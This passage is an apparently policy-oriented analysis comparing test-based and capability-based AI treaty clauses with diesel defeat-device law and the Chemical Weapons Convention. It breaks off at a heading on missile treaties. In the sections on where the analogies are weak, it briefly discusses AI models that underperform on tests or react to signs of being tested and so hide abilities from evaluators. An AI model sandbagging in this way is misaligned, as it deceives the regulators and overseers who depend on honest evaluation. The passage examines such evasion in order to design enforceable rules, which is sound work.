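Reducing a diesel car's NOx emissions usually has drawbacks for the owner. One method is exhaust gas recirculation, which feeds some exhaust back into the engine to lower the oxygen level and temperature of combustion. It generally raises fuel consumption and produces more soot, which can clog parts. Another method injects a fluid, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust. In good conditions this removes more than 90% of the NOx, but the fluid runs out, and manufacturers did not want customers to have to refill the tank between services.

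A computer in the car continuously adjusts how hard these systems work. Its program has tens of thousands of settings, many of which depend on temperature, speed or load. Engineers who know the test conditions know when the controls have to work well. In other conditions, the numerical limit didn't apply, and buyers care more about power, fuel and repair bills than about emissions. Both sides in the English case agreed that Euro 5 and Euro 6 cars of the period had to meet the limits only in the laboratory test.

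Suppose, with invented figures, that a car emits 170 mg/km at 20°C and 600 mg/km at 5°C. It passes the Euro 5 test and so complies with the limit, but in a country where half of all driving takes place at 5°C and half at 20°C, it averages 385 mg/km, more than twice the limit.

Lawmakers knew about this weakness before the NEDC took effect. In the late 1990s a committee of the European Parliament objected that the test room was warmer than most real driving conditions, and that most town trips were shorter than 3 km. The catalytic converters of the time began to work about 4 km into the cycle, so they would hardly work on a typical town trip. The committee predicted that manufacturers "will of course design their vehicles to meet the test cycle". In the 2007 regulation that set the Euro 5 and Euro 6 limits, lawmakers acknowledged that the cycle might need revising to bring road emissions into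 line with test results, but kept it for the time being.

Governments measured the gap between laboratory and road emissions more widely after the Volkswagen scandal of 2015. The British transport department reported in April 2016 that many diesel models far exceeded the limits on the road, although it found no software like Volkswagen's in other makes. German officials tested vehicles from several manufacturers on variants of the NEDC, such as starting with a warm engine, which is common in ordinary driving, and found that vehicles from each manufacturer exceeded the limits. The manufacturers' most common explanation was that their systems reduced emission control to protect components.

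### American truck engines

The United States had faced the same problem in the 1990s with diesel engines for heavy trucks. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested these engines in a laboratory at more than a dozen combinations of speed and turning force and averaged the results, according to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*. The engines passed, but after some time on the open road, their computers allegedly changed the fuel settings to improve performance, and emissions rose.

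In *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, the law scholar Cary Coglianese and his co-author Jennifer Nash put the excess emissions at more than a million tons of NOx. They cite one estimate that this equalled the pollution from 65 million additional cars a year, and they write that it may have contributed to more than 4,100 early deaths.

The EPA sued the leading truck engine manufacturers in 1998, and they agreed to pay $83 million, then the agency's largest enforcement settlement. They disputed the claim that they had installed illegal devices. Because the case was settled, no court decided where lawful engine tuning ended and cheating began.

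### Volkswagen

Volkswagen used a similar method for nearly seven years. Its software compared the car's movement with the known pattern of the test cycle. The car could start a journey in test mode, with strong exhaust recirculation. Once the driver accelerated in a way that didn't match the cycle, typically within seconds, the computer switched to a road mode with much less recirculation. An English court found that cars with the EA189 engine would have failed the test in road mode. In the United States, Volkswagen cars emitted up to 40 times the legal standard on the road.

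Repeating the official laboratory test would not have revealed this, because the software would have recognised the test each time. The discovery came from outside the regulatory system, through road tests of two Volkswagen cars that a small non-profit group funded and researchers at West Virginia University carried out. The US authorities opened an investigation in 2014, and the EPA issued Volkswagen a notice of violation in September 2015. Coglianese and Nash report that the chief executive resigned and that the company faced a $14.7 billion judgment.

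### Why a duty to pass a test can fail

Coglianese and Nash regard both scandals as failures of performance-based regulation, in which the law sets a result and lets companies choose how to achieve it. A carmaker knows its engines better than any official does, and this freedom lets it look for the cheapest way to make them cleaner, or just to pass the test. *The Law of the Test* (2017), their longer study of the truck engines, argues that flexibility makes evasion easier and may invite it, so regulators have to keep looking for tactics that satisfy the test but defeat its purpose.

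A test can also mislead companies that aren't trying to evade anything. The Regulatory Review describes the first American airbags, which manufacturers designed to pass a crash test that used dummies the size of an average man. The airbags saved many people of that size, but in otherwise minor accidents they killed children and smaller adults in front seats. The error lasted until these deaths, and regulators later added dummies of other sizes.

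These examples show that such failures happen, but not how often. Coglianese and Nash chose two scandals, and they point out that researchers have hardly studied how performance standards work in practice. They don't recommend abandoning such standards. Replacing the test with a general description wouldn't solve every problem either. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003) compares two possible rules for plants beside a railway. One requires the operator to keep the plants from becoming a fire hazard or blocking the view, and the other requires them to be at least three feet from the track. The general rule covers more dangers but leaves both the railway and the inspector to judge what it means. Clause A and Clause T differ in much the same way.

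### A second rule against defeat devices

Volkswagen's cars passed the test, so they complied with the numerical limit. But the company broke a separate ban on **defeat devices**, which are components or programs that weaken a vehicle's emission controls in normal driving. Without that ban, regulators would have had no case against the software.

The idea came from the United States, where the EPA had recognised the need for such a ban by 1972. The EU adopted a similar definition in 1998, after Bernd Lange, a member of the European Parliament, proposed it. Lange later recalled that he had worried about computers that could recognise the test cycle, and gave the American truck engines as an example.

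EU law defines a defeat device as an "element of design" that senses something, such as temperature, speed or engine load, and adjusts the emission controls in response, making them less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect in normal use. The law allows such a device if the engine needs it to avoid damage and run safely, if it works only while the engine starts, or if the official test substantially covers the conditions in which it operates.

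The definition separates tuning from cheating only roughly. An engine may lawfully pollute more on a motorway because its hardware copes badly with hard acceleration, provided no program turns the emission controls down. Volkswagen's switch between two modes is clearly unlawful. Programs that never identify the test but reduce emission control outside its conditions are harder to classify. The best-known type is the thermal window, which allows exhaust recirculation to work fully only within a range of outdoor temperatures. A window from 15 to 33°C covers the whole temperature range of the NEDC but excludes much of the European year.

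In the English case, the claimants argued that even a tiny, momentary reduction in recirculation at −10°C was an illegal device. Cockerill remarked that this would make all or nearly all Euro 5 and Euro 6 diesels unlawful. Some manufacturers took the opposite position, which she thought would have given them almost unlimited discretion as long as the car passed the test.

### The EU Court of Justice reads the ban broadly

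The EU Court of Justice first ruled on the definition in December 2020, in *CLCV*, a French criminal case. The facts suggest that the unnamed manufacturer was Volkswagen. French testers had found emissions up to 3.6 times higher than the approval figures. An expert calculated that if the recirculation valve had worked on the road as it did in the test, the cars would have emitted around 50% less NOx, especially in towns, and probably about 5% more carbon dioxide and some other pollutants.

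The court ruled that software could be an element of design, and that a device that improves emission control during the approval test is a defeat device even if the same improvement occasionally occurs in normal driving. Manufacturers had argued that reduced recirculation protected engines from clogging and ageing. The court rejected this because clogging and ageing are foreseeable in normal use, and it allowed the exception only for immediate risks of damage that make the car dangerous to drive.

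Later rulings extended the ban well beyond software that recognises the test:

- In *GSMB Invest* (2022), the court found that a Volkswagen thermal window of 15 to 33°C, combined with a cut-off above 1,000 metres, was a defeat device. It defined normal use by the driving conditions usual in the EU. A device that operated for most of the year under those conditions could never qualify for the engine-protection exception.
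- In a case brought by Deutsche Umwelthilfe, a German environmental group, the court considered the update that Volkswagen had installed to replace its two modes. The update cut recirculation to 85% between −9 and 11°C and to zero below that. The court ruled that even the partial cut counted.
- In a 2023 case against Mercedes-Benz, it decided that buyers of cars with illegal devices must be able to claim compensation from the manufacturer, and that official approval of the car didn't settle the matter.

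The German vehicle authority had approved Volkswagen's update, but after the EU ruling a court in Schleswig found the update unlawful as well. A manufacturer could pass the test, get official approval for a repair and still break the law. Here, broad wording protected the purpose of the limit but provided less certainty than the laboratory test.

### The English court reads it narrowly

On 10 July 2026 the English High Court decided the first part of a case brought by about 1.6 million owners of diesel cars. The trial covered sample vehicles from Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan. English law had kept the EU's wording after Brexit. English judges may consider rulings that the EU court made after the end of 2020, but are not bound by them.

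Cockerill held that *CLCV* was binding but had decided a narrower question, about devices that work better during the approval test in order to pass it. She chose not to follow several later EU rulings. Under her test, a defeat device must sense one or more features of the official test, including its boundaries, and its purpose must be to make the emission controls work better when it senses the test (official summary, High Court, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation*, 2026). Proof that the controls worked less well on the road was not enough.

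The manufacturers won on most points. *Court refuses claimants' application to stay the NOx emissions litigation against Mercedes* (2026), by Brick Court Chambers, whose barristers represented Mercedes-Benz, reports that the judge found one illegal device out of the ten alleged against that company and one out of the six alleged against Peugeot-Citroën. The judge found none in the Ford, Renault and Nissan cars.

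| Engine | Laboratory limit | EU Court of Justice | English High Court, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software recognises the test and switches modes | Passes | Defeat device | Defeat device |
| Recirculation falls outside a range of 15 to 33°C | Passes | Defeat device, unless the narrow safety exception applies | Defeat device only if its purpose is to work better when it senses the test |
| Hardware copes badly with hard driving, and no program turns it down | Passes | No device to prohibit | No device to prohibit |

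The court also said that if its narrow test proved wrong, most of the allegations would still fail, but it would find illegal devices in cars from each of the lead manufacturers. Solicitors Journal's *High Court ruling leaves car owners uncertain* adds that most of the sample cars would then contain one. Most cars could be unlawful even though most allegations failed, because one device is enough to make a car unlawful. The outcome for most of the sample therefore depended on which of two readings of the same sentence the court chose.

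A test of purpose can also make a program illegal even if it doesn't increase pollution. Leigh Day (2026), a firm of solicitors for the claimants, reports that the judge was not persuaded that the illegal Mercedes device had affected NOx levels in the sample car. A program that raised emissions on the road could be lawful if nobody had designed it around the laboratory test. The EU court's approach avoids this result but covers many programs that engineers wrote for other reasons, and a court must then examine each excuse.

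Even with physical measurements, the evidence in England was difficult. The claimants had to prove that a device made the emission controls less effective, while the manufacturers had to prove that any exception applied. Experts restored old versions of the software and tested the cars in the laboratory and on the road. The judge considered none of their methods for isolating the effect of one setting entirely satisfactory, because many settings change at once during a drive. The experts' reports ran to more than 10,000 pages. The hearings, held between October 2025 and March 2026, covered only legal questions about a few sample cars. An expert panel deciding whether a model is "able" to do month-long projects could expect a similar dispute but would need an answer sooner.

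The litigation continued after July. Dawn's *Carmakers win first round in lawsuits over diesel emissions* (2026) reported that Mercedes-Benz, Stellantis (the owner of Peugeot and Citroën) and the claimants were considering appeals. On 7 August another judge refused to pause the case and kept the October date for a trial against Mercedes-Benz on how to calculate compensation.

### How regulators repaired the test

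Regulators changed the rules for new vehicles while court cases over older cars continued. One approach caps emissions at any point within a broad range of engine speeds and loads, instead of capping the average over a drive. The United States adopted such "not-to-exceed" limits for truck engines after the 1998 settlement. An engine that is clean at the test points but dirty between them would exceed such a limit if the dirty points lie within the range. In its 2007 regulation, the EU asked the European Commission to consider limits of this kind.

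The EU instead replaced its laboratory cycle with a new one, the WLTC, and added a test on public roads called Real Driving Emissions (RDE). For RDE, testers attach a portable measuring device to the exhaust and drive in ordinary traffic.

| | NEDC | WLTC | RDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Rollers in a laboratory | Rollers in a laboratory | Public roads |
| Length | 11 km in about 20 minutes | 23 km in about 30 minutes | 90 to 120 minutes |
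| Top speed | 120 km/h | 131 km/h | Normally up to 145 km/h |
| Sharpest acceleration | 0.83 m/s² | 1.58 m/s² | No fixed pattern |
| Air temperature | 20 to 30°C | 18 to 28°C | A wider range than the NEDC |

The WLTC has faster and livelier driving, but its main test uses a temperature band as narrow as the old one, so an engine that weakens its emission controls in cold weather could still pass. The road test addresses this better because the engine has to stay clean over a wider range of conditions. Traffic also differs on every trip, so software can't match the drive to a stored pattern.

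The Real Driving Emissions (RDE) test still has published boundaries. Roughly a third of each trip must take place in towns, a third on rural roads and a third on motorways, and the start and finish may not differ in altitude by more than 100 metres. Engineers can tune a car to those boundaries, but to do so they have to make it clean in much of the driving that people do, which was the aim of the law.

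The EU began RDE monitoring in April 2016 and made the road test compulsory for new type approvals in September 2017. It then phased in road limits, set by multiplying the laboratory limit by a conformity factor. The first factor for NOx was 2.1, so a Euro 6 diesel car with a laboratory limit of 80 mg/km could emit up to 168 mg/km on the road. The later factor of 1.43 reduced this to about 114 mg/km. Part of the allowance covered the lower accuracy of portable instruments, and the rest gave manufacturers time to adapt.

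Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the 2.1 factor in court. In 2018 the EU's General Court agreed that the Commission had no power to use a technical rule to loosen a limit set by the Parliament and the member states. The Court of Justice overturned this judgment in 2022 because the cities weren't entitled to bring the case, so it never decided whether the factor was lawful. A treaty that leaves its test protocol to a technical body risks a similar dispute, because changing the protocol can change what is prohibited as much as changing the threshold score can.

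The law at first set no limit on the gap between such a car's laboratory and road emissions, then capped it at 88 mg/km and later at about 34 mg/km. These caps apply only to valid test trips, so a car may exceed them on a trip outside the test boundaries.

The EU also made it harder to hide a defeat device. Since May 2016, manufacturers have had to describe their normal emission strategy and every "auxiliary" strategy that changes it in particular conditions. By July 2017 they also had to declare that a vehicle contained no prohibited defeat device. In guidance from January 2017, the Commission told approval authorities to demand proof of catastrophic engine damage before accepting engine protection as an excuse. The rules for the next standard, Euro 7, require similar documents, but a manufacturer may leave out an auxiliary strategy that doesn't push emissions over the limit. This lets officials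 concentrate on the strategies that do, and it gives manufacturers a reason to keep their cars clean outside the laboratory.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Emissions law had a great advantage that an AI treaty would lack. Testers can measure NOx in milligrams per kilometre both on the road and on rollers, and everyone agrees on what the unit means, so the two figures are directly comparable. A score on Suite S has no such counterpart outside the test. A model's record on real projects comes closest, but it has no agreed unit.

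Outsiders can also buy a car and test it. A university team exposed Volkswagen's years of deceiving regulators by testing two of its cars with portable instruments. But a forbidden AI model might run only inside a government laboratory, where no independent group could test it.

Courts could also examine the cause of the gap, because engineers could recover the software from a car, find the setting that reduced recirculation and see what triggered it. A language model has no labelled setting that makes it perform worse in a test. A poor score might come from deliberate training to underperform, a badly chosen harness or the model's response to signs that it is being tested.

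A treaty rule that copied the English court's requirement of purpose would not cover a model that performed worse under test conditions if no developer had intended this. A rule closer to the EU court's reading would cover the hidden ability, because it would apply whenever the model could do more in ordinary use than in the test, whatever the reason. But it would also expose honest developers to accusations whenever a better harness raised a model's performance.

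Detecting evasion quickly also matters more for AI. Excess NOx caused harm gradually, and regulators could still order recalls and repairs after seven years of cheating. Supporters of an AI limit fear harms that no government could repair, such as the loss of human control, so discovering evasion after several years would be too late.

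## How does the Chemical Weapons Convention combine an open definition with lists?

The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids states to develop, produce, keep or use chemical weapons. It defines those weapons broadly and attaches precise lists to guide inspectors, whereas European vehicle emissions law relies on a number and a test and adds a broad rule to stop cheating. The Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997. SIPRI's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) described it as the most comprehensive disarmament treaty ever negotiated.

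The convention's definition depends on what a chemical can do, so supporters of Clause A could cite it as a precedent. But states have argued much more about a chemical's purpose than about its effects, and a ban on AI ability would have to work without considering purpose.

### What Article II defines

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical as toxic if its effect on the body "can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm" in people or animals, regardless of its origin or how it is made. The words "can cause" describe an ability, so a chemical that has never hurt anyone is still toxic if it could. Article II doesn't specify a test or dose that would prove that a chemical has this ability.

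Almost any substance is harmful in a large enough amount, so this part of the definition excludes very little. It covers many medicines and the chlorine that cleans drinking water. Banning all such chemicals would deprive hospitals and waterworks of chemicals they need. Article II therefore treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this rule the **general purpose criterion**.

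Article II permits four kinds of purpose: peaceful work such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons; military activities that don't depend on poisoning anyone; and law enforcement, including riot control. *What is a chemical weapon?*, an article on the specialist website The Trench, points out that this wording makes prohibition the default. On that reading, an accuser doesn't have to prove a plan of attack if no permitted purpose explains the stock of chemicals.

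The condition on types and quantities lets a panel judge a chemical's purpose from physical evidence that inspectors can measure. Suppose a town's waterworks use ten tonnes of chlorine a year. A store of twelve tonnes fits that purpose. Five hundred tonnes at an army depot, next to empty shells, would not, even if the officers said the chlorine was for treating water. Article II also covers hardware, so a munition specifically designed to poison people is a chemical weapon even before anyone fills it.

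### What the schedules do

The **schedules** are three lists of chemicals in an annex to the Convention. They name some chemicals individually and others as families, which saves the parties from naming every variant, as the OPCW explains. *Fundamental Provisions*, a government guide from India's National Authority CWC, says the chemicals were chosen on the basis of toxicity, history of use in chemical warfare and commercial usefulness. The table below combines the criteria in the *Annex on Chemicals* with the consequences that The Trench describes.

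| Group | Which chemicals belong there | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Past chemical weapons, their close relatives and key ingredients, with little or no permitted use | States may make only small amounts, under strict OPCW supervision |
| Schedule 2 | Chemicals that pose a significant risk as weapons or ingredients, and that industry doesn't make in large commercial quantities | Declarations, inspections and controls on transfers |
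| Schedule 3 | Past chemical weapons and other risky chemicals or ingredients that industry may make in large quantities | Declarations and inspections, with more allowance for commercial use |
| Unlisted | Everything else | Firms report some kinds of chemical if they make more than a set quantity |

States weigh several criteria for listing a chemical. One is whether its toxicity and other properties would enable someone to use it as a weapon, for which the annex sets no numerical threshold. States also consider the chemical's commercial use, because the lists determine how much inspection a factory has to accept.

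The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that its schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". An unlisted chemical is a weapon if someone intends to poison people with it, and a listed one is lawful in a permitted amount for a permitted purpose. The ban therefore rests on the definition, while the lists determine what states must declare and which sites inspectors routinely visit.

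These two jobs need different evidence. An inspector checks a declaration by identifying a chemical and looking for it on the list. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) describes a network of designated laboratories that analyse samples independently and must take proficiency tests to keep their status. Deciding whether a chemical is a weapon also requires judging amounts, circumstances and intentions. States can request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, and the OPCW can investigate an alleged attack.

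Article II relies on a test in one place. A plant equipped to make Schedule 1 chemicals generally counts as a chemical weapons production facility, but plants with a capacity of less than one tonne a year are exempt. Capacity means the output that one or more test runs demonstrate under conditions "optimized for maximum quantity", or a calculated figure if no test result exists. A plant that makes 200 kilograms a year but could make three tonnes is therefore not exempt. AI testers would call testing a plant at its maximum output strong elicitation. It works for factories because a tonne made in a test run is the same as a tonne made in ordinary production.

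### Why the drafters wanted more than a list

Diplomats considered controlling poison gas by type soon after the First World War. At the Washington Naval Conference in 1922, a committee of experts concluded that states could not restrict the manufacture of any particular gas, because several had large and growing peacetime uses. They also rejected limits based on the kind of gas or its effects on people. The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol* quotes a writer of the time who thought the American experts firmly favoured unrestricted gas warfare, so their objections may not have been purely technical.

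The conference overruled the experts and agreed to ban the use of gas in war. That treaty failed, but the Geneva Protocol of 1925 took the same approach. A ban on use in war doesn't have to allow for peaceful purposes, because using gas as a weapon has no peaceful purpose. States that also wanted to ban possession had to distinguish weapons from industrial chemicals. Technical committees of the League of Nations worked on this for several years, and the draft treaty considered at the disarmament conference of 1932–34 contained the first complete version of the general purpose criterion. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also uses this criterion.

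The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention nearly included something like a test score. At the end of 1989, the draft sorted toxic chemicals into classes by the dose that kills half of a group of test animals (Bernauer, *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, 1990). Published figures for this dose came from different methods, so the delegations had unanimously adopted recommended laboratory procedures in 1982. Like Clause T, the draft had a named test, a protocol and a number. But the number only classified chemicals, and the rules on purpose and quantity still determined whether a stock was lawful.

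Negotiators had difficulty defining classes of chemicals by toxicity. They noted that they might have to move the threshold for the most toxic class once someone had measured mustard gas by the agreed method, because they already knew it was a weapon and wanted the class to include it. They also disagreed about whether toxicity figures could define the mildest class at all. Bernauer expected these definitions to matter less as the lists grew, and the final Article II contains no toxicity figure.

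A list alone would have had gaps. Delegations worried about "novel agents", poisons that had not yet been discovered or turned into weapons. They also argued over weapons that mix two chemicals on the way to the target. The Soviet Union and its allies wanted the treaty to name these weapons, while the United States thought that the general definition covered them. Bernauer foresaw that the ingredients might one day be ordinary commercial products, which no treaty could ban outright, and that the general purpose criterion would then apply in the last resort. An ingredient may be fairly harmless until someone turns it into a weapon, and in a 1982 paper Sweden had also preferred to classify key ingredients by purpose and quantity rather than toxicity.

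The lists made the definition usable. Bernauer called the definition very general and thought officials would need more detail to oversee the destruction of stocks and check factories. He also expected states to find a list easier to update than an article of the treaty.

### Chlorine in Syria

Armies used chlorine as a weapon from April 1915, but it is on none of the Convention's schedules. The Trench gives two reasons. No negotiator in the late 1980s and early 1990s believed anyone would choose it as a weapon again, and the world makes and uses more than 55 million tonnes a year, far too much to inspect.

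Events in Syria proved the negotiators wrong about chlorine's use. In April 2020, the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team reported reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin, a Schedule 1 nerve agent, on the town of Ltamenah on 24 and 30 March 2017, and a cylinder of chlorine on 25 March. HSToday reported that the OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of member states, then gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the weapons used on all three dates. The investigators and the council treated chlorine as a weapon just as they did sarin, although chlorine is not on the Convention's lists.

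In January 2023 the team reached a similar finding about chlorine dropped on the town of Douma in April 2018. In both cases, the investigators had to establish that the chlorine came from a weapon and who had dropped it, but they did not need to test whether chlorine is toxic.

The open definition did not prevent a political dispute. Russia, Syria's ally, tends to stress the schedules over the general purpose criterion, and The Trench linked this to Russia's position on chlorine. States also disagreed about whether the OPCW should name attackers. They gave it that task in June 2018, but only by a vote, because several members opposed the decision, according to CBW Events. SIPRI's *Chemical and biological security threats* describes how this division strained the organisation during 2019. An expert panel on AI could face the same resistance even if every party accepted the wording of the limit.

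### Salisbury and the change to Schedule 1

On 4 March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) recounts what followed at the OPCW, where Kelle worked at the time. Britain identified the poison as a novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had reportedly studied, and said it was "highly likely" that Russia was implicated. Russia called the accusation unfounded. An OPCW team collected its own samples, and designated laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. In June the same chemical caused a second poisoning in nearby Amesbury, which killed one person.

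None of the schedules listed the novichok agent used in the poisoning, so making it would not have violated a treaty that banned only listed chemicals. It still counted as a chemical weapon under Article II, because a poisoning of this kind serves no permitted purpose. The OPCW's report did not use the name novichok and called the substance a toxic chemical, which was all the definition required.

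The gap did matter for inspection, since listing a chemical brings declaration duties and, for Schedule 1, especially strict verification, as Costanzi Research explains. Several states therefore wanted to add the new agents to the schedules. *Article XV* offers two very different ways to change the text.

An ordinary amendment requires a special conference, which at least a third of the parties must request. A majority of all parties must vote for the amendment, with none against, and every state that voted for it must then ratify it.

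Changes to the schedules follow a simpler procedure. The head of the OPCW has 60 days to evaluate a proposal, and the Executive Council must issue its recommendation within 90 days of receiving it. If the council recommends approval and no state objects during the next 90 days, the change is approved. It takes effect 180 days after the OPCW notifies the parties, unless they choose another period. If a state objects, the decision goes to the next session of the Conference of the States Parties, where all members sit. Without objections, the steps add up to about a year.

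The novichok proposals took longer because states objected. The dates of adoption and entry into force come from the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019), and the other dates come from Kelle.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2018 | Guatemala raises the possibility of changing the annex, and Russia asks the OPCW to draft changes, but neither makes a formal proposal |
| October 2018 | Canada, the Netherlands and the United States make a joint proposal |
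| 30 November 2018 | Russia submits its own package of five elements |
| 14 January 2019 | The Executive Council approves the joint proposal, and Russia dissociates itself without blocking it |
| 25 February 2019 | The council votes to reject the Russian package, largely because one element doesn't meet the criteria for Schedule 1 |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects to the joint proposal, and Burundi objects to the rejection of Russia's |
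| 27 November 2019 | The Conference adopts the joint proposal and a modified Russian one together, by consensus |
| 7 June 2020 | The changes take effect |

Changing the schedules took nearly 20 months from the first formal proposal, and the changes took effect 27 months after the Salisbury poisoning. They were the first since the Convention came into force in 1997. Industry also had an interest in the exact wording. The Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC* notes that the content of Russia's proposal became public when the US Department of Commerce asked for comments on how the additions might affect business. In January 2020 the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) explained the new duties to governments.

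The longer list was soon incomplete. In August 2020, less than three months after the changes took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a nerve agent. Germany asked the OPCW for help, and analysis of his samples revealed a substance that combined features of several newly listed chemicals but was not on any schedule. The general purpose criterion still covered it. Kelle concludes that lists are inherently limited as a way of applying a general ban, and he recommended that states reaffirm and clarify the criterion at their 2023 review conference.

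He also questions whether the new entries solved the underlying problem or only masked it. Russia had suggested that Britain use the Convention's bilateral clarification procedure, but Britain raised the case at the OPCW without invoking any formal procedure. The laboratories identified the substance, but the OPCW made no finding about who had used it.

### The 2021 decision on law enforcement

Law enforcement is one of the permitted purposes, and states have long disagreed about how far it extends. During the Vietnam War, the United States used irritants and herbicides on a massive scale. Most countries considered this illegal under the Geneva Protocol, but the United States did not. Bernauer describes the difficulty this created for the new treaty. Covering irritants with no exception to the ban on use would stop police from using tear gas, but leaving them out of the definition would let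 armies use them in battle.

The Convention's final text regulates riot control agents by purpose, forbidding their use as a method of warfare but allowing it for domestic riot control. Article II defines such an agent as an unlisted chemical that can rapidly cause irritation or disabling effects that soon disappear. Chayes, Meselson and Smith argue in *Proposed Guidelines on the Status of Riot Control Agents* that every such agent is also a toxic chemical and so falls under the general purpose criterion. On their reading, a government may hold tear gas only for permitted purposes and in amounts that fit those purposes.

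A harder dispute concerned chemicals that act on the central nervous system, including anaesthetics and other drugs with medical uses. In 2002 Russian forces released such an agent into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding hundreds of hostages, and more than a hundred hostages died. The release seemed to be law enforcement because it was meant to end a siege, but its effect was closer to that of a chemical weapon.

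In December 2021 the Conference of the States Parties decided by vote that the aerosolised use of chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. The decision left the schedules and Article II unchanged, but stated how the parties understood the words "law enforcement" in the definition. Listing the chemicals would have worked poorly because the same drugs have legitimate uses in surgery. However, a decision by vote is weaker than an amendment, and a state that voted against it can argue that the majority had no power to bind it to a new reading.

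### Where the arrangement is weak

A government can lose the open definition when it writes the Convention into national law. If the law covered only the scheduled chemicals, a prosecutor could not have charged someone for making the Salisbury agent in 2018, or for filling a bomb with chlorine. Some legislators have avoided this. Kiribati's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 2006* has one offence for chemical weapons and another for Schedule 1 chemicals, and Botswana's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition)* law repeats the Convention's condition on types and quantities. But officials can confuse the lists with the definition even where the law keeps them apart. In a set of questions and answers, India's National Authority CWC describes Schedule 1 chemicals as "Chemical Weapons" and Schedule 3 chemicals as dual-use.

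A second weakness is that inspectors mostly look for the chemicals on the lists. The inspection regime also covers some plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, but it does not cover chlorine. The novichok agents are an example of how long a forbidden programme might go undetected. In 2018 Britain accused Russia of failing for many years to declare programmes that dated from the 1970s. If that is right, Article II had outlawed any remaining stock since 1997. Reports of the agents had circulated for years, and the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board considered them in 2011 but found no information that could confirm them. States could have requested a challenge inspection, which is meant for such suspicions, but none did so in the Convention's first 25 years.

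Purpose is also open to argument even when the facts are clear. Bernauer gives the example of masks and suits, which soldiers need both to survive a chemical attack and to launch one. Sweden proposed limiting protective purposes to defence against an adversary's use, but withdrew the proposal while the negotiators discussed a wider ban on military preparations. The final Article II simply permits protective purposes. A panel that found a large stock of suits would need other evidence of their purpose.

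### How far the comparison with AI holds

The Convention is good evidence that states will accept an open definition in a binding treaty. Some 193 states have joined, agreeing to forbid even weapons that nobody had invented when the treaty took effect. AI abilities also change in ways that drafters can't foresee, so this precedent counts in favour of Clause A.

The Convention is much weaker evidence that an expert panel could decide what a model is able to do. Its parties rarely need to dispute whether a chemical can cause harm, since toxicity is a fairly stable property and the definition's threshold is low. A model's ability depends on its tools, its budget and the number of attempts, and the parties to an AI treaty could argue about each. The Convention's drafters placed much more weight on "intended" than on "can cause". Clause A relies entirely on "can cause", which the Convention has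 hardly tested.

If negotiators copied the whole general purpose criterion, an AI clause would forbid any model able to do month-long research unaided unless its owner intended it for a permitted purpose. Almost every developer could meet that condition, because the same model might speed up medical research, so the clause would limit use rather than capability. The owner's good intentions would also give no protection against harms that don't depend on them, such as the loss of human control. A ban on a capability may therefore have no permitted purpose to exempt, which would leave the general purpose criterion without a function.

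The condition on types and quantities doesn't carry over well either. Ten tonnes of a chemical may be an ordinary supply while 500 tonnes may suggest preparation for war, but a developer can copy a model as often as it likes. The closest equivalent to quantity is the amount of computing power the owner uses to run the model. A panel might be suspicious if a model ran on a hundred thousand chips when its stated purpose needed only a hundred, but the excess could have many lawful explanations.

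The Convention's rules for Schedule 1 chemicals are the part most like a capability ban. Companies can't produce these chemicals in bulk, even for a harmless industrial use. States may make small amounts for a few purposes, such as research and protection, mostly at one supervised facility. An AI treaty could include a similar exception to let safety researchers study a forbidden model. But the strictness of the Schedule 1 rules depends on a closed list, and inspectors can tell whether a substance is on it by analysing a sample.

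Competent laboratories should identify the same chemical in the same sample, as several did after Salisbury, but a model's test score depends on the harness as well as the model, as with Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3. A treaty could list models by name, but developers release new versions every few months, and each would fall outside the list, as the substance in the Navalny case did.

Errors in the schedules also do less damage than errors in a test would under Clause T. When the lists omitted chlorine and the novichoks, inspectors had no routine reason to look for them, but both remained illegal as weapons under the general definition. Clause T has no general definition, so a model that its test misses is lawful. Negotiators could limit a score to the role the schedules have, triggering declaration and inspection.

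Parties to an AI treaty would need to revise their list much faster than the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention revise theirs. The Convention's schedules went unchanged for 23 years, and the first changes took effect nearly 20 months after they were formally proposed. AI models went from solving almost none of FrontierMath's hardest problems to solving nearly all of them in 14 months.

Investigators in Syria, Salisbury and the Navalny case began with a poisoning, so they had victims, samples and a place to search, and could infer the chemical's purpose from how it had been used. A panel enforcing a ban on AI capabilities would have to make its finding before anyone had used the model to do harm, often with no incident to investigate.

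## How have missile and nuclear test treaties chosen between "tested" and "capable"?

Missile negotiators have to decide what a weapon can do, because a missile's danger depends on how far it can fly and what it can hit. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention rarely have to decide this about a chemical. American, Soviet and Russian negotiators used two kinds of wording. Under a "tested" rule, a weapon counts as able to do only what it has done in a test. Under a "capable" rule, a weapon breaks the limit if it could do the forbidden thing, even if nobody has seen it do so.

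A "capable" rule works like Clause A. A "tested" rule resembles Clause T because it depends only on test results, but those results come from tests a state runs for its own purposes instead of an agreed examination.

### Two promises in the ABM Treaty

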